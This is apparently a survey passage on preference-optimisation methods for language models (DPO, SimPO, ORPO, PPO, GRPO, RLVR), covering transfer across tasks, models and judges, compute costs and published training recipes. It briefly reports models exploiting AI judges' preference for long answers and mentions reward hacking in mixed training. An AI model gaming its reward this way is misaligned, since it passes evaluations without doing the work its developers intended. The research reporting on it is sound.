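When Ahrabian and colleagues compared their best DPO and SimPO runs directly, a reward model scored SimPO higher 51.1% of the time and DPO higher 47.5%. They recommend starting with SimPO because it is less sensitive to its settings and its best run produced responses 23% shorter than DPO's. Their test prompts came from a different dataset than the training pairs, so the comparison is also modest evidence of transfer.

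### Changing the task

The methods in Li's 1.5B experiment differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task used for training. On the harder problems in MATH, they differed by 0.54 points. On three general tests of knowledge and common sense, the trained models' averages differed by at most 0.47 points, and all were within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

Li notes that SimPO rose from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH, while SGRPO fell from first to fourth. These changes of rank aren't meaningful, because with 5,000 problems and an accuracy near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the whole spread of scores. The experiment shows that large gains on school mathematics left no visible difference on other tasks, but not that the methods would do equally well if trained on MATH.

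Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, instead trained models afresh on each task to compare 17 algorithms. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing the dialogues in HH-RLHF. They gave every algorithm the same tuning budget and did more than 3,500 runs in total. The table shows selected win rates over the SFT model on 200 prompts, as judged by models of two sizes. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method from 1992, used here with an estimate of the expected reward subtracted from the actual reward.

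| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 52% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |

IPO was among the best methods for summaries but no better than SFT for dialogue. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an 18-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best algorithms, but their dialogue results contradict this. Most of the other gaps between the top methods are too small to rank them. Their DPO collected new preferences during training, so these figures don't show how offline DPO performs.

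### Changing the model family

Two models of similar size can also respond differently to the same method. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three instruction-tuned models, training with LoRA on versions of UltraFeedback. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the resulting models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions in eight categories.

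| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |

ORPO ruined the Llama model, seriously damaged the Qwen model and left SmolLM almost unchanged. It had ranked first among Li's 20 loss functions and scored highest on Llama 3.1 8B in the tuned comparison. SimPO gave the Llama model its largest gain and SmolLM its largest drop, but both changes are under 0.3 points on 80 scored turns, so they may be noise.

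The ORPO collapse may have more to do with how people use the method than with its loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO's best learning rate was 20 times higher when training started from a base model, as intended, than when it started from an SFT model. They also found that keeping ORPO's imitation term when training a model that had already been through SFT cut the model's length-adjusted win rate from 24.1% to 13.4%. A setting that works for a base model could easily ruin an instruction-tuned one.

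Sinha and colleagues mainly studied what each method does inside the network. After DPO, a simple classifier using the hidden representations of the Llama and Qwen models was worse at telling chosen from rejected responses, even though both models' MT-Bench scores rose slightly. For now, such internal measurements don't seem to predict which gains will transfer.

### Changing the judge

Many reported gains are win rates from an AI judge. These judges tend to favour long answers, and both DPO and full RLHF make answers longer, so part of an apparent gain may come from length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported that, on three datasets, RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer, and concluded that this called PPO's improvements into question.

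In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for answer length in AlpacaEval 2. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from the difference in length between the two answers. The adjusted win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length.

Adjusting for length can change which method wins. In one experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, DPO had a raw win rate of 20.0% and ORPO 17.8%. After the adjustment, ORPO led 24.1% to 23.4%. On Arena-Hard, whose scores they did not adjust for length, DPO led 17.5% to 15.3%. None of these gaps is much larger than its margin of error, but someone writing a paper on either method could have chosen the measure that favoured it.

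Other features of style, such as headings, lists and a confident tone, may also impress a judge, and correcting for length removes their effect only to the extent that they correlate with length. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer and colleagues found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and that judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety.

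The size of a gain also depends on the judge. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 56 points to a still large 31 when GPT-4o replaced an earlier version of GPT-4 as the judge.

The pairwise methods' lead on Llama 3.1 8B reappeared on MT-Bench with a different judge, Kimi K2.5, and the 14B mathematics results were scored without a judge. This makes the split between pairwise and pointwise losses more credible than most rankings of individual methods.

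### What a win rate leaves out

A single win rate can also hide differences that matter to users. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained the 2023 model LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on general instructions and safety data. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which PPO's reward model picks one of 16 responses from the SFT model. Llama-3.1-70B judged factuality, safety, conciseness and proactivity, meaning here whether the model offers a helpful alternative when it refuses a harmful request. They measured response diversity separately. In a check on 1,920 responses, human annotators agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

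The clearest differences appeared on unfamiliar safety prompts. The table shows how often each model, sampled at a low temperature, answered harmful requests it should have refused.

| Method | Same source as the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
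| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |

On familiar prompts, the four trained models look reasonably safe, but on DataAdvisor, ORPO's failure rate is about 20 times DPO's and more than 100 times PPO's. Every model refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests at this temperature, so PPO and DPO did not achieve their lower failure rates by refusing everything. Best-of-16 sampling failed even though it used PPO's reward model, probably because the SFT model seldom wrote a refusal for the reward model to pick.

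No method was best at everything. DPO and KTO kept their factual accuracy best on new prompts, but were often less concise than the SFT model. PPO tended to be more concise. DPO's long answers also made it the most proactive on new prompts, which helps when it refuses a harmful question, though the length counts against it on ordinary ones. By one measure based on meaning, every method except ORPO made responses less diverse. A judge asked only which answer is better would combine all these differences into one score, and would probably reward some of the extra length.

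### Does full RLHF transfer better?

Researchers have tested full RLHF much less in this way. Neither Gorbatovski and colleagues nor Ahrabian and colleagues included it. Li ran online reinforcement learning only at 0.5B and 1.5B parameters because each run needed two processors. As a result, nobody knows whether SGRPO would have kept its lead at 7B, where the offline rankings changed.

A gain from one reinforcement learning algorithm does not guarantee a gain from another. Where comparisons exist, the details of the algorithm matter at least as much as they do for direct methods. In Li's 1.5B runs, models trained with GSPO and CISPO, two other versions of the GRPO loss, solved only 39.6% and 5.2% of GSM8K problems, far fewer than with SGRPO. In experiments by Spangher and colleagues, PPO scored 7 to 12 points lower than REINFORCE with a baseline.

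GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline did well on both summaries and dialogue, but IPO did not. Online DPO also did well on both, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for transfer between those tasks. In the three model families that Sinha and colleagues tested, PPO and GRPO changed the MT-Bench score by at most 0.15 points in either direction, so they neither did harm nor produced a gain that could transfer.

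The most direct evidence comes from Janiak and colleagues, who measured how far each model's scores fell from familiar to unfamiliar prompts. At the low temperature, PPO's scores fell by an average of 8.6 points on AlpacaEval's prompts and DPO's by 13.8. Most of PPO's advantage came from proactivity, and its factual accuracy fell further than DPO's. On sequences of instructions, PPO's drop was smaller at the low temperature (6.2 points against 7.9) but larger at the high one (7.9 against 4.7). On Reddit summaries, DPO's scores fell less at both temperatures. The study used one old model and a single final configuration of each method, so it doesn't establish a general advantage for either. It is unproven that full RLHF's gains transfer better, mainly because few replications have included it.

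## Computing cost and what published training recipes use

Computing cost affects which methods researchers can test and which ones developers choose for the models they release. Full RLHF needs memory for its extra networks, but generating responses usually adds more to the cost.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Training a network takes far more memory than only running it. With 16-bit arithmetic and AdamW, the usual optimiser, each trained parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the value and two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its value. A 7-billion-parameter network therefore needs 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen.

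The table applies this rule to four methods. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results a network stores during a training step, because these depend on batch size and response length.

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | All weights trained | Same, with a 0.5B reward model | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model | 252 GB | 239 GB | 29 GB |
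| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB | 127 GB | 29 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB | 126 GB | 15 GB |
| SimPO | Policy | None | 112 GB | 112 GB | 15 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, mostly because of its value network. GRPO has no value network, and *A Brief Overview* (2026) reports that this saves a lot of memory and computation. The only remaining difference in memory use between GRPO and DPO comes from the reward model, so a small reward model brings GRPO's memory use close to DPO's. It reduces PPO's memory use much less unless the value network is also made smaller. PPO would need 135 GB if the reward model and value network each had half a billion parameters.

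Because the reference policy's log probabilities on a fixed dataset never change, developers can also compute them once, store two numbers per pair and remove the network from memory. For 60,000 pairs, the stored numbers take up about half a megabyte. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists this as a way to save memory in DPO. It reduces the total to 112 GB, the same as SimPO.

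Online methods can't do this, because the policy generates its responses during training. Several recent recipes drop the KL penalty instead, which makes the reference policy unnecessary. If a program also scores the responses in place of a reward model, GRPO has no frozen networks left and needs 112 GB as well.

LoRA saves the most memory. A typical set of added matrices for a 7B model has about 40 million parameters and needs 0.6 GB, on top of 14 GB for the frozen weights. Switching the matrices off turns the policy back into the reference, so the reference doesn't need a second copy. The PPO figure assumes that the value network shares the same frozen weights. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with LoRA on a model with 120 billion parameters. By the same rule, training all its weights would take 1,920 GB, while the frozen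 weights take 240 GB. LoRA may not always be an option, though. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that GRPO with LoRA was unstable in preliminary experiments, and describes training all the weights instead.

Online training also needs memory that the table omits. The software that generates responses usually keeps its own copy of the policy, another 14 GB, and a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. In a 7B model built like Llama 2, the cache needs about 0.5 MB per token, or 17 GB for a single response of 32,000 tokens. Many newer designs have a cache several times smaller.

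### Why generation takes so long

A DPO step is much like an SFT step on two responses, with an added forward pass through the reference policy for each. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two of them for the forward pass. Each response in a DPO pair therefore takes about eight operations per parameter and token position, six for training and two for the reference policy. The pair takes 16, or 2.7 times as many as one SFT example. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), DPO with LoRA took an estimated 32.6 hours on one H100 processor, 3.0 times as long as the 11.0 hours for SFT.

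Generation is slow because a network has to produce a new response one token at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of an existing response in one pass. A response of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 sequential passes, and in each pass the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured hardware use and timing during reinforcement learning for a family of open models developed at the Allen Institute for AI. Even after they optimised their software, the processors that generated responses used only 1% of their arithmetic capacity but 43% of their memory bandwidth. In a typical step of their main reinforcement learning runs, generation took about 1,000 seconds and training took 125.

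Olmo 3 also provides the best figures for comparing how much computing time DPO and reinforcement learning use. Its Instruct models answer directly, while its Think models write out long chains of reasoning first. All went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which programs check most of the answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the processor time for each stage of the final runs.

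| Model | DPO, GPU-hours | RLVR generation | RLVR training | RLVR total relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,305 | 472 | 17 times |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 times |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 times |
| 32B Think | 661 | 68,500 | 27,400 | 145 times |

At $2 per GPU-hour, which Ettinger and colleagues assume, DPO cost about $1,300 for the 32B Think model and RLVR cost about $192,000. RLVR cost more for Think than for the 32B Instruct model mostly because Think trained on more text, about 18.7 billion tokens against 0.56 billion.

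The factor of 145 overstates DPO's advantage because it leaves out the GPU time used to generate the responses in the preference pairs. For the Think models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 200,000 chosen responses. Morrison and colleagues include this work in data generation but do not report it separately from other stages. If those responses averaged 10,000 tokens and took as much GPU time per token as the RLVR responses, they would have required about 7,300 GPU-hours, and the factor would fall to about 12.

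Developers can reuse preference pairs in as many DPO runs as they like, whereas every reinforcement learning run has to generate its own responses. The Olmo developers used this to experiment extensively. Experiments took 97% of their 67,269 GPU-hours of DPO, and the final runs took 1,947. Reinforcement learning used 59 times as much processor time as DPO in the final runs, but 21 times as much when experiments are included.

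Results were similar in a smaller project described in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), where RLVR took 1,697 GPU-hours, while further pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation took 327 together. In the more compute-intensive part of RLVR, generation accounted for 81% of each step with an 8B model and 87% with a 30B one. In the first part, which used less compute, it accounted for only 37% and 23%.

### Asynchronous generation

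In the simplest online loop, each step waits for the longest response in its batch. In the Olmo 3 runs, responses averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, so this loop would have wasted up to 54% of the generating capacity. Continuous batching avoids this by starting a new response as soon as any other finishes.

Asynchronous training also divides the processors into two groups. One group generates responses continuously, while the other updates the policy with the responses that have arrived. These responses come from a slightly older version of the policy, so the loss corrects for the difference with a probability ratio, as PPO's does.

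Many systems also update the weights on the generating processors in the middle of a response. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another open reasoning model, describes pausing generation briefly whenever a new version of the policy is ready, loading the new weights, and then continuing the unfinished responses. A single response can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

Ettinger and colleagues added these changes one at a time and measured the effect. Their earlier software generated 881 tokens per second. Continuous batching raised this to 975, better coordination between processes to 1,358, and updates in the middle of responses to 2,949. A 7B training run that had taken 15 days took 6 with the newer software, and the resulting model performed about as well.

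*MOLT* (2026) compares asynchronous and synchronous training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Asynchronous training completed 12,000 updates in 68.6 hours, 2.4 times faster than synchronous training, which took 164.8 hours. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.8% for asynchronous training and 48.9% for synchronous. Overlapping generation and training can at most halve the total time, so part of the speed-up must come from no longer waiting for the slowest response. With the step times from Olmo 3, overlap alone would save only 125 of 1,125 seconds.

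*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) proposes a more cautious version that avoids out-of-date responses. Training begins as soon as the first responses arrive, but the generating processors keep the same weights until the next round. This keeps the data on-policy but requires some waiting.

*TAILROLL* (2026) reports that if an asynchronous system permanently assigns each prompt to one processor, some processors build up queues while others run out of work. Interruptions can also bias the data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for two open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, notes that short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting unfinished responses from scratch would teach the policy to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's system therefore saves each token as it is generated and resumes from the last one saved.

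None of this depends on the loss, so online DPO could use the same software. It has worked well with responses up to 100 updates old, which suggests that it would tolerate the delay, at least on mathematics. The large difference in cost is therefore between offline and online training. The modified offline training in *Humanline* was over six times faster than online GRPO, which shows that avoiding generation can still be worthwhile.

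### Recipes from InstructGPT to OLMo 2

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with a reward model and PPO. Meta trained Llama 2 similarly in 2023, but combined PPO with rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several responses and is fine-tuned on the one that the reward model scores highest.

In late 2023, Zephyr was trained with DPO on pairs of responses judged by an AI model. Meta adopted DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, for models with up to 405 billion parameters. It reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO at that scale and did better on tests of instruction following. Meta used DPO iteratively, collecting new preferences on responses from its latest models in each round.

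Later in 2024, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 kept DPO and added RLVR as a third stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same sequence for the institute's next models and reports that RLVR improved them further. Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a loop with many rounds of feedback.

### A published test with and without DPO

Ettinger and colleagues kept DPO for Olmo 3 because their SFT model had learned all it could by imitating the available reasoning models. When they trained a development version further on responses from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO raised the score to 72.9 when they paired the same responses, as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from a much weaker Qwen model.

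Neither response in these pairs came from Olmo. This fits poorly with the evidence that a model learns best from its own responses, but the gap in quality between the paired responses was much larger here than in most of those experiments.

They also ran RLVR on the 7B Think model with and without DPO beforehand. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks and the scores on two of them.

| Training | Average | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
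|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone scored slightly higher on average than RLVR alone and used a small fraction of the processor time. RLVR was much better at teaching the model to follow precise instructions, which programs can check, and combining the two gave the highest overall score. The scores come from single runs, with 1,000 steps for RLVR, so the gaps of one or two points between averages are uncertain.

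Ettinger and colleagues gave the DPO and SFT models up to 32 attempts at each problem from a mathematics competition. The DPO model solved more problems even with many attempts, which suggests that DPO helped it reach some solutions that the SFT model could not, and didn't only make it more consistent at problems it could already solve.

The two stages can also have opposite effects on the same benchmark. DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 12.7% to 35.2%, and RLVR raised it again to 67.8%. DPO also raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 42.2% to 69.7%, but RLVR then lowered it to 59.8%.

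### The newest open models

Reports from 2026 give online reinforcement learning a larger role. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists SFT followed by three stages of reinforcement learning: RLVR, training on software engineering tasks, and RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage that covers tasks from mathematics to chat and safety, using asynchronous GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), RLVR and RLHF run together, and the system sends each response to the appropriate checking program or reward model. None of these reports includes offline DPO in its account of the main stages.

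DeepSeek also relies on online training. DeepSeek's model card for V4 describes separate specialists, trained with SFT and GRPO, which a final stage combines into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that this stage uses on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The combined model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for every token, by minimising

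$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big]$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. With one specialist, this is equivalent to the RLHF objective with β = 1 and the specialist's implicit reward, $\log(\pi_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as the reward. The correspondence between policies and rewards on which DPO rests therefore reappears in an online method.

NVIDIA and DeepSeek disagree about how to combine tasks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages. DeepSeek prefers to train separate specialist models because mixed reinforcement learning often makes a model worse at some tasks.

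DPO is still in use. Olmo 3 and *CantoneseLLM v2* both include a preference optimisation stage, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that recent systems increasingly combine offline and online stages. DPO seems most useful to developers who want to improve a model with little compute before an expensive run, or who can't afford the expensive run at all.

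### Whether reasoning models made RLHF cheaper to adopt

Developers who train reasoning models already have software that generates and scores millions of long responses. To add human preferences, they need new prompts and a reward model or AI judge, but not a new training system. For example, about a fifth of Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, and a language model graded many of the responses while programs checked the mathematics and code. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions, the model's chat scores fell, but training on the mixture preserved them.

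Free software has lowered the barrier for others. One such framework, *MOLT*, reaches 92% of the speed of a more heavily optimised system with about a third of the code. Work on reasoning models has therefore probably made online RLHF easier to adopt, although none of these reports measures the saving.

The runs themselves still take a lot of compute, and failed runs add to the total. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports that failed attempts at RLVR used another 775 GPU-hours, more than twice the total for all the other stages.

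### What a recipe cannot prove

A published recipe shows that a method was good enough for one developer to release a model, but it doesn't show that the method was the best choice. Most published recipes are for open models, because developers of closed models disclose little about their current training.

Limited time and money also shape open developers' training recipes. Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning experiments took too long and cost too much for them to test every dataset and algorithm. For the same reason, they reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model. They stopped their longest run while the model was still improving because they lacked compute.

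Labs also choose recipes partly out of habit. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come from one institute and use the same three stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* follows the general recipe of its smaller predecessor, and DeepSeek built V4's training system on the one for V3.2. The reports from 2025 and 2026 therefore represent only a few independent decisions.

Few reports include results for the option that the developers rejected. Meta reported its conclusion about PPO for Llama 3 but not the scores behind it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that RLVR matched or beat a heavily fine-tuned SFT model in every area tested, but the comparison did not include DPO. The Olmo 3 experiment is the closest to the comparison needed. It supports running DPO before RLVR, but it did not test whether online DPO or PPO with a reward model would have been a better middle stage.
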